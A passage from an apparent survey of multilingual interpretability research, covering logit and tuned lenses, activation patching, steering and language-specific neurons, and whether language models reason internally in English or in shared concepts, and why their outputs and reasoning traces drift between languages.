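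Schut and colleagues conclude that the models make their key decisions in a space centred on English, a stronger claim than Wendler and colleagues made. If English sometimes leaks from the middle layers into a Chinese trace, their result for parts of speech suggests that it should do so mostly at content words. Technical terms such as "polynomial long division" in QwQ-32B-Preview's traces fit this prediction, but "maybe" and "wait a minute" don't fit it well.

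Later work suggests that the English phase persists in more multilingual models but gets weaker. *OpenSeal* (2026) followed two 7B models through training on a Chinese fill-in task. Throughout, both had a clear English phase around layer 24 and moved towards Chinese in deeper layers, but English was generally weaker in the model with the more multilingual training. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found a similar pattern on translation prompts that involved no English. English competed strongly with the target language in Llama-2-7B, less in Aya-23-8B and least in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. Instruction tuning made little difference, although they had expected it to push models towards English because its examples are often less multilingual than the pretraining data.

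### When the layers use different codes

The lens is based on the assumption that middle layers represent information the same way the last layer does, but nothing in training requires this. Only the last activation is multiplied by the output matrix, so earlier layers can use any encoding that later layers can process.

The assumption clearly fails for some models. The logit lens was introduced in 2020 to look inside GPT-2, where it works reasonably well, according to Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. On an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21. With BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistical structure of the activations drifts from layer to layer and often changes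 sharply at the end, so applying the output matrix to an earlier layer can give misleading results.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, puts a small conversion in front of the logit lens:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b).

Each layer has its own matrix A and row of numbers b. Belrose and colleagues left the model unchanged and adjusted A and b until the lens's probabilities on ordinary text were as close as possible to the model's final ones. The tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens at every depth, including in models where the logit lens had failed.

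This training creates a new problem, however, for finding a latent language. In the toy example, the later layers add (0, 8) whenever the model writes Chinese. A tuned lens trained on Chinese text would therefore set b to (0, 8). It would then convert (7, −1) to (7, 7) and give 花 a probability of 88% at the middle layer, hiding the lean toward English. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason. When Bayazit and colleagues ran both lenses on the same activations, the tuned lens gave more weight to the language of the task and less to English. This could mean that it removed either a distortion or real evidence of a latent language.

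### One activation, two languages

The text used to fit a lens can determine which language its output is in. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with the Jacobian lens, which uses sample texts to estimate how changes in a middle layer affect the last one. Earlier in 2026, researchers at Anthropic had applied this lens to a Chinese prompt and taken the English tokens it produced from the middle layers as evidence that the model was computing in English. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that the Anthropic paper's core claims held up on Qwen 3.6 27B. It also describes early signs that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" become active in that model when it processes ambiguous sentences.

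He et al. gave Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK and took the activation at layer 26. A Jacobian lens fitted on English text gave "London" as the top token, while one fitted on Chinese text gave 伦敦 (London) from the same activation.

Lenses fitted on English and on Chinese often disagreed about the top token. In Ministral-3-8B, they disagreed for 64% to 100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. Lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed for only 1% to 10%, so chance differences between samples can't be the reason. In Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens gave mostly Latin script across layers and the Chinese lens mostly Chinese script for 39 of the 80 prompts. Such splits were less common when each lens was fitted on 300 texts rather than 100.

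The two answers may still have a common source. He and colleagues broke down the rows of Qwen's output matrix into features that different tokens can share. At layer 26, the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top scores for 75% of the prompts, although the top tokens differed for 51%. "London" and 伦敦 were one such pair. The activation seems to hold something about London that either word can express, much as the concept-space account would predict, and the choice of lens determines the language.

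This objection is strongest against fitted lenses. Wendler and colleagues used the plain logit lens, which isn't fitted to any text, so a poorly chosen sample can't bias it towards English. But it relies on the output matrix, which the model learns in training, and Llama 2's training data was nine-tenths English.

### Only the words in the vocabulary

Any lens of this kind can only produce tokens, so if a middle layer holds an idea that no token expresses, the lens will return the nearest tokens or spread the probability over many. It also misses any part of an activation that the output matrix doesn't use. In the toy example, a third number could record that the flower is a gift for someone's mother. If every token's row had a 0 in that place, this number would affect the lens's output only by changing the size of the other two numbers during normalisation.

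The vocabulary covers some languages better than others. Zhong and colleagues note that Llama 2 has no single token for many Japanese characters and has to build them from several pieces. A middle layer that held a language-neutral concept might then look English because only English had a one-token word for it. It can also be hard to tell which language a token belongs to. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the lens on models that reason in Japanese, but could only sort tokens into English and non-English because Japanese and Chinese share so many characters.

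Researchers can reduce these problems by deciding in advance which words to count, but then the results depend on the list. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages and applies a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. A concept whose probability is spread over many languages may fall below this threshold in all of them.

Frequent tokens can also have an advantage. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the ten most frequent tokens dominate the predictions of early layers, while rarer words that suit the context mostly appear deeper in the model. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens's average probabilities for GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's actual ones by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the gap was 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared,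 which differ 75-fold in size.

A general preference for common tokens can't account for the whole English phase in Llama 2, since the lens produced "flower" for a prompt about flowers. But it could make the English lead look larger than it is. Suppose training had given "flower" a slightly bigger row in the output matrix, (2.5, −1) instead of (2, −1). An activation of (7, 0), which favours neither language, would then make "flower" about twice as probable as 花. Bayazit and colleagues found that the logit lens gave much more weight to English when its output could be any word than when they compared only known translations.

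### Other probes, and words that nothing uses

Another way to look for a latent language is to compare where activations lie instead of decoding them into words. Bayazit and colleagues recorded activations for texts in each language, fitted a statistical cluster to each language at every layer, and then calculated which cluster a new activation most resembled. On the same activations, this method found less English than the logit lens did. The gap was clear in models such as Llama-3.1, where the lens still showed a strong English signal but the activations already most resembled the cluster for the task's language. In the two model families whose training they could follow, the two methods seldom identified the same leading language at any stage of training.

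Cluster-based measures can also mislead. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) tested a related measure, the share of tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own. It was 3% for both XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, and OPT-6.7B, which was trained mostly on English. Yet after fine-tuning on English tasks, XGLM did much better than OPT on the same tasks in other languages, with an average score of 0.55 against 0.41. Holmström and colleagues attribute such errors to anisotropy, the tendency of activations to concentrate in a narrow cone. A few directions can then account for most of the variation, and a method that keeps only those may lose the information about language. As Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows the true latent language of any activation, so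 the methods can't be checked against known answers.

Even a correct reading shows only that a word can be recovered from the activations. Later layers might compute 花 from other parts of the activation without using whatever made "flower" readable. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between scripts, therefore treats lens readings as evidence of what can be decoded, not as direct evidence of a cause. It also limits them to the last ten layers, because readings from earlier layers are less reliable.

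To test whether a model uses a signal, researchers can change its activations and see what happens to the output. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, did this for translation with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying from a prompt that asked for English began to turn the output English at layers 15 and 16. This worked equally well when the copied activation came from a different sentence. The sentence's content carried over only from layer 17, and the choice between most other languages came around layers 22 to 24. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B went through the same stages in the same order, and logit-lens readings supported the sequence. The English signal in these middle layers therefore affects the output, but it first appears as a default language, without the sentence's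 content.

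## Shared concepts or hidden English

Chinese has separate words for an older brother (哥哥) and a younger brother (弟弟), while English often uses just "brother" for both. If a model reads a Chinese puzzle about a 弟弟 and the logit lens shows "brother" in the middle layers, the model may have translated the word into English and lost the information about age, unless it stored that somewhere else. Or the middle layers may hold a concept of "younger brother" that all the model's languages share, and "brother" is just the nearest token the lens can show.

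In the previous section's flower example, the second number in an activation was negative for English and positive for Chinese. If the model translates into English, a Chinese text about a flower might give (7, −7) in a middle layer, which is as strongly English as an English text. If the concept is shared, the Chinese and English texts might both give (7, −1), which belongs to neither language but is slightly nearer to English words. The lens's top token is "flower" in both cases. Schut and colleagues also consider another possibility, that the model works in the language of the input.

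The answer affects what a switch in a reasoning trace means. If the model works in English, a Chinese trace is a running translation, and an English word in it, such as "undefined", is one the model left untranslated. If concepts are shared, the model determines meaning separately from language, so the switch to 接下来 ("next") in the counting puzzle would change the wording but not the next step. If each language has its own machinery, a switch could give the model different knowledge or methods.

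### Moving a concept between prompts

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a source prompt S and saves the activation at one token and one layer. The researcher then runs it on a target prompt T, overwrites an activation at the same layer, and lets the remaining layers finish. In symbols,

h(T, token i, layer j) ← h(S, token i′, layer j).

If the output moves towards what S would have produced, the copied activation held information that the later layers use.

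Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) did this with the 32-layer Llama 2 7B in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. Each source prompt gave five German words with their Italian translations, then asked for the Italian translation of another German word, such as the word for "book". Each target prompt asked for the Chinese translation of a French word with a different meaning, such as "lemon". They copied the activation at the last token, just before the translation, from the source prompt into the target prompt, and repeated this at every layer for 200 pairs of prompts.

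| Layer of the copied activation | Most likely output | Concept | Language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Target's | Target's |
| 12–16 | limone ("lemon" in Italian) | Target's | Source's |
| 17–31 | libro ("book" in Italian) | Source's | Source's |

So at layer 12 the activation already specified Italian but not yet a book. Llama 2 7B seems to determine the output language first and the concept a few layers later. The middle stage was less pronounced in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that these models determine the two closer together.

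None of these copies produced the Chinese word for "book". To get it, Dumas and colleagues copied activations from the word to be translated instead of from the end of the prompt, and overwrote the chosen layer and all later ones. When they started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model translated "book" into Chinese, so the copy had changed the concept without changing the new prompt's output language.

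This could happen in two ways. The model might represent the concept of a book separately from any language and have one procedure for expressing concepts in Chinese. Or it might represent something like "book in German" and have a procedure for translating from German to Chinese. With ten languages, the first design needs 10 procedures and the second needs 90.

To tell them apart, Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept over five input languages: German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each activation is a shared concept part c plus a language part, the average is

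(1/5) Σ (c + language partₖ) = c + the average of the language parts,

and the concept survives. If concept and language can't be separated, the average is a muddle of five words, and translation should get worse. In fact the correct Chinese word became more probable than when they copied from a single source prompt. The same happened in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and the deliberately multilingual Aya 23 8B. Averaging five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words didn't help, so the gain came from combining languages. Dumas and colleagues compare it to a majority vote, in which four languages can correct a word that the model has misread in the fifth.

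The translation result is weaker because Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so the average included an activation from the word the model had to produce. Dumas and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment, where they copied averaged concepts into prompts that asked for a dictionary-style definition. For English definitions, the average included no English words. The definitions were about as close to the real ones as those the model wrote when given the English word directly, or closer.

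These results are good evidence against separate machinery for each language, at least for the simple, picturable words in the tests. They don't rule out hidden English, though. If a model turned the German, Dutch and Russian words into the English "book", their activations would be nearly identical, and the model would still pass the tests when those activations were averaged.

### The opposite of "small"

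Tracing a model's path from a French question to a French answer would be more informative if it showed whether an English word comes in between. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces such paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the model's neurons with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as smallness or the start of a French quotation. For a given prompt, the researchers could then draw a graph of how the features influenced one another and the output.

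The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt, for instance from its opening quotation mark, and led to an output feature such as "big" in Chinese. Of the 27 features that the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts. However, a feature can be active without mattering to the answer, and only 10 of the 27 remained in all three graphs after the researchers removed the less influential ones.

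Next, they replaced parts of the computation in the model itself.

| What they replaced | Result |
| --- | --- |
| "Opposite" with "synonym", using features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| "Small" with "hot", using features from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| The features that detect the prompt's language with those for another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

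The swap to "synonym" worked only when the new features were at about four times their natural strength in the English prompt. The researchers used six times the natural strength, a level they call unnatural. The features may carry only part of the signal, and the rest of the network may still be computing an opposite.

English did have a special position. The shared "large" features connected more strongly and directly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, which depended more on features for saying a particular word in that language. English quotation marks worked mostly by suppressing features that would have suppressed "large" in English and promoted its equivalents in other languages. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representations are multilingual and that English is the default output.

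A default of this kind could explain the English words in Chinese traces without any hidden English reasoning. If the features for writing Chinese were too weak at some point, the shared concept would still directly promote an English word. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a study of unintended code-switching, also divides generation into a process that maintains the target language and one that represents meaning. The language process could fail while the model still represented meaning normally.

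The opposite of "small" is only one example, and Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For a broader test, they compared paragraphs on many topics with their translations. For each pair, they divided the number of features active in both texts by the number active in either. If two texts each activate 100 features and share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. Translations overlapped most in the middle layers, and the first and last layers were much more language-specific. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

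### Steering in English and in other languages

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations instead of replacing them. To push a text towards love, for example, a researcher can subtract an activation for "hate" from one for "love" and add the difference, v, to the model's activations as it writes:

h ← h + γv,

where γ sets the strength. Schut and colleagues used this to test for hidden English. If meaning is fully shared, a direction calculated from French sentences should steer French text as well as one calculated from English sentences. If the model chooses its words in English, the English direction should work better.

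Schut and colleagues chose 72 words, such as "animal" and "thermodynamics", and wrote 10 sentences and 10 open-ended prompts for each in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. A trial counted as a success if the model's continuation contained the intended word and didn't collapse into stuttering. The English directions generally worked best, even for text in other languages. They were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer. The researchers take this as evidence against a universal concept space.

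Yet their directions for the same word in different languages were very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. If each direction consists of a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length p, and the private parts are unrelated, the similarity between two languages is 1 / (1 + p²), so a value of 0.8 makes p equal to 0.5. The private part could be real information about the language, but it could also be noise, since each direction came from a small number of sentences. If the English directions were less noisy because the model was trained on far more English, they would steer better even in a completely shared space.

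Averaging directions across languages could distinguish these explanations. If each language's private part is noise, averaging five languages would shrink p from 0.5 to about 0.22 and raise the similarity to the shared part from 0.89 to 0.98. The average should then steer better than most single languages, perhaps including English. If the model chooses words in English, averaging the English direction with others should make it steer less well. Dumas and colleagues' averaging results support the noise explanation, but they come from different models and a different task.

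*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller advantage for English. The researchers named their hypothesis after a neuroscience theory that one brain region combines the meanings of what people see, hear and read. They propose that a model's middle layers similarly combine meanings from different languages and kinds of data in a shared space, which can be partly interpreted through the model's dominant language.

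Wu and colleagues steered the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text by adding the difference between "Good" and "Bad", or their Spanish or Chinese equivalents, at layer 17. They used 1,000 openings in each language. English words generally worked about as well as words in the language of the text. They worked clearly better in one case, when the researchers steered Llama 2's Spanish text toward negative sentiment. The average sentiment score there was 0.144 without steering, 0.143 with Spanish words and 0.097 with English ones.

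Many different continuations can express the same sentiment, but Schut and colleagues required a particular word, so an English preference in choosing words could affect their test more. Their test also couldn't detect the kind of loss in the brother example, because its Mandarin word list for "brother" includes 哥哥 (older brother), 弟弟 (younger brother) and the general 兄弟. A continuation about the wrong brother could still count as a success.

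### Models with another dominant language, or none

The hidden English hypothesis predicts that models trained on little or no English shouldn't use it internally, but shared concepts could exist in any multilingual model.

Wu and colleagues compared the activations for 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences with the same meaning. Translations had more similar activations than unrelated sentences did, especially in the middle layers. This was true of the mostly English Llama 2 and Llama 3, the mostly Chinese Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, whose training data was relatively balanced.

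The language that the logit lens showed varied by model. When Llama 3 read Chinese text, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. When Baichuan-2 read English, its middle layers looked Chinese. In BLOOM no language clearly dominated, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. Translations still had similar representations in BLOOM, so a model can have shared representations without a visible latent language.

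More recently, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different proportions of English and traced how they handled equivalent questions. The models formed shared representations and used consistent circuits across languages. A small set of frequently active language features in the final layers determined the output language, and changing them changed the language. According to a survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a shared space also forms in the middle layers of models trained without any English, for example on French, German, Arabic and Chinese.

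The survey concludes that shared reasoning is a fundamental architectural property of language models. That goes further than the evidence, because these models all learned their representations from data. But a model that has never seen English can't be translating into it, though it could still favour another language, as Baichuan-2 favours Chinese.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared how models carry out grammatical processes in English and Chinese, and found evidence that models use the same circuit when the two languages share a process. This gives some independent support to the view that models don't process each language entirely separately.

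### Which disagreements are real

Much of the dispute is about what to call the same finding. Wendler and colleagues describe a concept space that lies closer to English than to other languages. Wu and colleagues describe a shared space that can be read through the dominant language, and Lindsey and colleagues describe multilingual features with English as the default output. All three descriptions would fit an activation of (7, −1). The transcoder study uses both vocabularies, reporting shared multilingual representations but also referring to decoding from a "pivot language" in the final layers.

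Even Schut and colleagues, whose conclusion is the most English-centred, found a good deal of sharing. They took activations for the same question about a capital city in two languages and mixed them in different proportions. If both contain the same fact, the mixture should still give the right city:

α · (Ottawa + Dutch) + (1 − α) · (Ottawa + English) = Ottawa + a mixture of Dutch and English.

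The mixtures generally gave the right city, and their accuracy fell between the accuracies for the two languages, but the models tended to answer in English. We would expect this if the models used the same facts for both languages and answered in English by default.

The steering results are harder to reconcile, because one finding is that English works best and the other is that it works about as well as other languages. Differences in task, model and noise could explain the gap, but researchers would need to run both tests on the same models to find out. The results on model size also conflict. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, while Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models share more and larger ones have room for language-specific representations. Their four models also differ in training data and vocabulary, so the comparison can't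 isolate the effect of size. Anthropic's comparison looks more relevant because it measured feature overlap directly, but it involved only two models.

Findings about grammar also appear to conflict. Schut and colleagues found that function words usually didn't appear in English first, and they contrast this with a 2025 study by Brinkmann and colleagues, which found that languages share representations of grammatical concepts. Both findings can be true, because a model may have a shared feature for "plural" or "definite" without any English word for the logit lens to show. But the result for function words does rule out, at least in some models, a complete English sentence in the middle layers that the model then translates word by word.

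On balance, the evidence favours concepts that are shared across languages but biased towards the dominant one. The evidence is strongest against separate machinery for every language and weaker against a mild form of hidden English, in which the model chooses some content words in English before writing them in another language.

### From single words to long reasoning

Most of these experiments involve one word, such as a translation, an opposite, a capital city or a topic to mention. A reasoning trace may contain thousands of words, and each step can depend on earlier ones. Averaging a model's representation of "book" over five languages doesn't show that the model works through a proof the same way in all five.

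Some results go beyond single words. Wu and colleagues gave Llama models sums such as "4=1+3" and, just before the last number, added the difference between activations for the English words "two" and "three". The altered model wrote 2 instead of 3, and then usually added "+1" to make the sum correct. At high strengths this happened in more than 90% of 846 sums. The difference between the English words' activations therefore affected arithmetic written without words, and the model's next step usually compensated for the changed number. But the calculation is very short and involves no change of language.

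Models may share more features between languages when texts are longer. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, revisited Anthropic's comparison of translated paragraphs and found that feature overlap increased with length. This could have been an artefact, since longer texts give irrelevant features more chances to become active in both languages. To check, they compared only the first and last sentences of English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more than the first when they were translations of each other, but less when they were unrelated. They think the model builds up a fuller understanding as it reads, though they present the work as preliminary. If the same is true of reasoning traces, a language switch late in a trace should disturb the underlying representation less than one near the start.

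Shared concepts in the middle layers don't make a model equally good in every language. In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues start with a model that can answer a question in English that combines several facts, but fails on the same question in another language. They ask whether the model lacks the facts or can't access them. If concepts are shared, the model might know the facts but fail to reach them from the other language's words, or fail to express the result.

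This matters more in a trace than in a one-word answer, because the model takes its own output as input. After a switch to Chinese, the early layers, which are among the most language-specific, process Chinese tokens at every later step. An error there could change the reasoning even if the concept behind the first Chinese word was the same as in English.

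## How the output language is chosen, and how the choice goes wrong

Even when several languages share a concept, the model has to express it with a token from one of them. In the flower example, 花 had a probability of 88% and "flower" 12% because the later layers had added (0, 8) to an activation of (7, −1). If they had added only (0, 2), the last activation would have been (7, 1), and the probabilities would have been 60% and 40%. The meaning would be the same, but the model would often write it in the wrong language. A switch like this, caused by chance or a failure of language control rather than by anything in the reasoning, is a slip.

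### A second-language word with a 2% chance

Suppose a model is reasoning in English and has two candidates for the next word, an English one with a probability of 98% and its Chinese equivalent with 2%. Those are the probabilities at temperature 1. At temperature T, the odds of the Chinese word are

(0.02 / 0.98)^(1/T).

A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so the chance of the Chinese word falls to about 0.04%.

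Longer traces give the word more chances to appear. Most tokens are nearly certain, so suppose that a choice like this comes up once every 100 tokens. If q is the chance of the Chinese word at each choice and the draws are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in n choices is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Temperature | One choice | 1,000-token trace (10 choices) | 10,000-token trace (100 choices) |
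| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 0.4% | 4% | 32% |
| 1 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 51% | over 99% |

At temperature 1, only the shorter trace would usually stay entirely in English. So a single Chinese word in a very long trace needs no special explanation, even if the model strongly prefers English.

Lowering the temperature helps here only because one English word is far ahead. If 49 English words shared the 98% equally, all 50 candidates would have the same score, and the Chinese word would keep its 2% at any temperature above zero. The effect of nucleus sampling, a common setting that keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to reach a total probability p, also depends on how the probability is spread. With p at 0.75, the software would always discard the Chinese word in the first case but might keep it in the second. Slips under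 these settings therefore require a fairly flat distribution.

### Neurons and features for one language

Something in the model has to make words in one language more likely than their equivalents in others. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for it in individual neurons. They ran text in seven languages through Llama 2 and recorded how often each neuron was active in each language. For each neuron, they scaled the seven rates to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy. A neuron that is active on 90% of Chinese tokens and 2% of tokens in each other language would score 0.57, while one that is equally active in all seven would score 1.95. They took the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, leaving out any that weren't often active in at least one language.

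Next, they set the neurons for one language at a time to zero. With the Chinese neurons off, GPT-4's average rating of Llama 2 70B's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, while turning off random neurons hardly changed it. For each of the six languages they tested this way, turning off that language's own neurons did the most damage.

In one of the damaged answers, the model kept much of the meaning but lost control of the language. The prompt, in Simplified Chinese, asked it to describe reaching the top of Mount Everest. The model still described a climber who felt excited at the summit, but it wrote in Traditional characters, put a full English sentence in the middle, and once gave the mountain's name as 珠my朗ma峰, with Latin letters in place of two of the five characters.

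Traditional and Simplified characters are two ways of writing the same language, so these neurons may partly control script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which uses the same entropy method, argues for a similar view. The label "language-specific" is also loose, because a neuron can qualify even if several languages share it, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out. Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlapped.

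Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, found even greater damage with a different method. They turned off about 0.13% of the neurons in Vicuna 7B, those that mattered for every text they tried in a given language. The model's average score for summaries in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian fell from 26.6 to 0.37. Turning off these neurons affected reading as well as writing. When they turned off only the language-specific neurons in the last layers, the average for languages other than English fell by just 1.1 points. The score measures overlap with a reference summary, so the model must still have been writing mostly in the right language. Earlier layers may already have determined the output language, which would fit Qian and Scherrer's patching results.

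Steering neurons tests control better than removing them, because steering can change the output language without breaking the text. Tang and colleagues raised the neurons for the prompt's language to their usual level of activity. Llama 2 70B then answered 99% of Indonesian prompts in Indonesian, up from 40%, with no loss of quality. They also asked a question in Spanish about time management with the Spanish neurons turned off and the Chinese ones turned on. The answer was in fluent Chinese except for its first word, "Time".

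Newer methods need fewer components. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into features much as Anthropic's transcoders do. For each language, they kept the features that were active in all 100 sample sentences and discarded those that random strings of tokens also activated. This usually left fewer than five features per language in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the top two made the model worse at predicting text in that language but hardly affected the others. Wong and colleagues could also use the features to choose the output language when a prompt asked for a translation without naming the target language. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) reports that changing a small set of dimensions gives similar control while preserving meaning, and that as few as 50 sentences are enough to find those dimensions. *Multilingual Steering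 by Design* (2026) argues that small changes work reliably only at depths in the model where shared and language-specific information are in balance.

English is an exception in these studies. Tang and colleagues found 836 English neurons in Llama 2 70B, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and Wong and colleagues saw almost no effect when they removed the English features. These results fit Lindsey and colleagues' finding that English is the default output language. But an English default can't explain why o1 switched from English to Chinese.

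### Language confusion and flat distributions

Researchers who study unwanted language switches in ordinary answers call them language confusion. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for it that covers 15 languages. In 2,600 of its prompts, users write in the language they want the reply in. Another 4,500 are in English and ask for a reply in another language.

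The benchmark has three measures. The line-level pass rate is the share of replies in which every line is in the right language. The word-level pass rate is the share of those replies that also contain no stray words, which for languages like Chinese and Arabic means no English dictionary words. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is low if either is low. If 99 of 100 replies to Arabic prompts are in English and the other is entirely in Arabic, the line-level rate is 1%, the word-level rate is a misleading 100%, and the combined score is 2%.

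GPT-4 Turbo passed the line-level test on 99.3% of the same-language prompts. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B passed on only 46.0%. It answered none of the Korean prompts entirely in Korean, a failure too consistent to be explained by chance in sampling. Its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, passed on 99.0%.

Single stray words are more likely to be accidents. Marchisio and colleagues examined 15 Chinese replies by Command R, a model from their company, Cohere, and found nine places where it began to use English. On average, the sampling software was choosing among 3.56 tokens at these points and 1.61 elsewhere, with entropies of 1.23 and 0.36. In one reply, the English word "called" was the third most likely candidate, with a 22% chance. Nine cases are very few, but they are consistent with the calculation in the 2% example.

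Stray words became much more common at higher temperatures. Across six languages that don't use the Latin script, Command R's word-level pass rate was 97.2% at temperature 0, 94.2% at 0.7 and 86.5% at 1. For Chinese, it fell from 95.9% to 74.7%. Sampling therefore accounts for most of the stray words at temperature 1, but it can't explain the 2.8% of replies that failed at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. The replies were at most 100 tokens long, far shorter than most reasoning traces.

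Chance seems to matter less in Qwen3-8B. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used translation prompts that tend to cause confusion and looked at points where a token in the wrong language was among the candidates. That token ranked first 56.74% of the time, so greedy decoding would have chosen it. Yet a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time, so the model nearly always had a suitable word available but often ranked it too low.

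One reason is that some tokens have longer rows in the output matrix, which raises their scores, as the bigger row for "flower" did in the earlier example. If two tokens fit equally well but one has a row 10% longer, it scores 22 when the other scores 20, which makes it 7.4 times as probable at temperature 1. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens had rows among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens from less common languages. A Chinese word can therefore be chosen over a Hebrew one even if it fits no better. But as Zhang and colleagues note, this can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, since both have many long rows.

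### Failures in the last layers

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, used the tuned lens to list the ten most likely tokens at each layer of Llama 3 8B, just before the model either switched language by mistake or continued correctly. English led in the early and middle layers in both cases. The correct language overtook English in the last few layers only when the model continued correctly.

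The two groups had to differ at the last layer, because the researchers sorted them by what the model wrote. English led in both groups until late in the network, which is the useful finding. A lens can be biased towards a language, but the same bias would apply to both groups.

Nie and colleagues then tested whether late neurons caused the failures. They compared Llama 3 8B with a version trained on multilingual instructions, and picked the 100 neurons whose contribution to the wrong token fell most after that training. When they turned these neurons off in the original model, the average share of lines in the right language rose from 36% to 78%. Chinese improved from 24% to 89%, but Korean only from 24% to 40%. Scores on two other language tasks fell slightly. In many of the failures, then, the model could already write the right language, but neurons favouring the wrong one prevented it.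 This is consistent with the results of Zhao and colleagues, who removed neurons that supported the intended language.

In another repair, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the last activation which groups of scripts should be allowed next, and the software blocked the rest. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share of replies with stray Latin characters fell from 4.4% to 0.4%. The network learned from the model's own rankings, corrected for row length, which suggests that the activation already held most of the information about the right language.

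Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, trained a model only at the first wrong-language token in a reply. In one test, they trained on eight candidate tokens, three of them in the wrong language. The probability of seven other wrong-language tokens also fell, although they were not among the eight. That would make sense if the tokens depend on a common signal for their language.

Choo and colleagues also checked whether the repair made the models less accurate. When they penalised unwanted languages other than English, the share of replies without a stray word rose from 96.7% to 99.2% and accuracy hardly changed (58.4% before, 58.1% after), so the stray words don't seem to have been helping. When they penalised English too, accuracy fell from 58.2% to 56.2%. They attribute this drop to English being a main language for reasoning and knowledge in these models, although the broader penalty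 may also have disrupted the models more.

### How one slip can become a passage

Because each token becomes context for the next, one English word in a Chinese text makes further English more likely. A switch that began by chance can then continue with high probability, and only its first token would look unusual in the token probabilities.

Nie and colleagues tested how much the first wrong-language token matters. They found where Llama 3 8B first used the wrong language, replaced that token with one from the multilingual version of the model, and let Llama 3 write the rest. The line-level pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, and from 19.3% to 57.3% for Chinese. This closed about half the gap to the multilingual model, which scored 96.8%. The remaining failures show that Llama 3 still tended to drift into the wrong language after the replacement.

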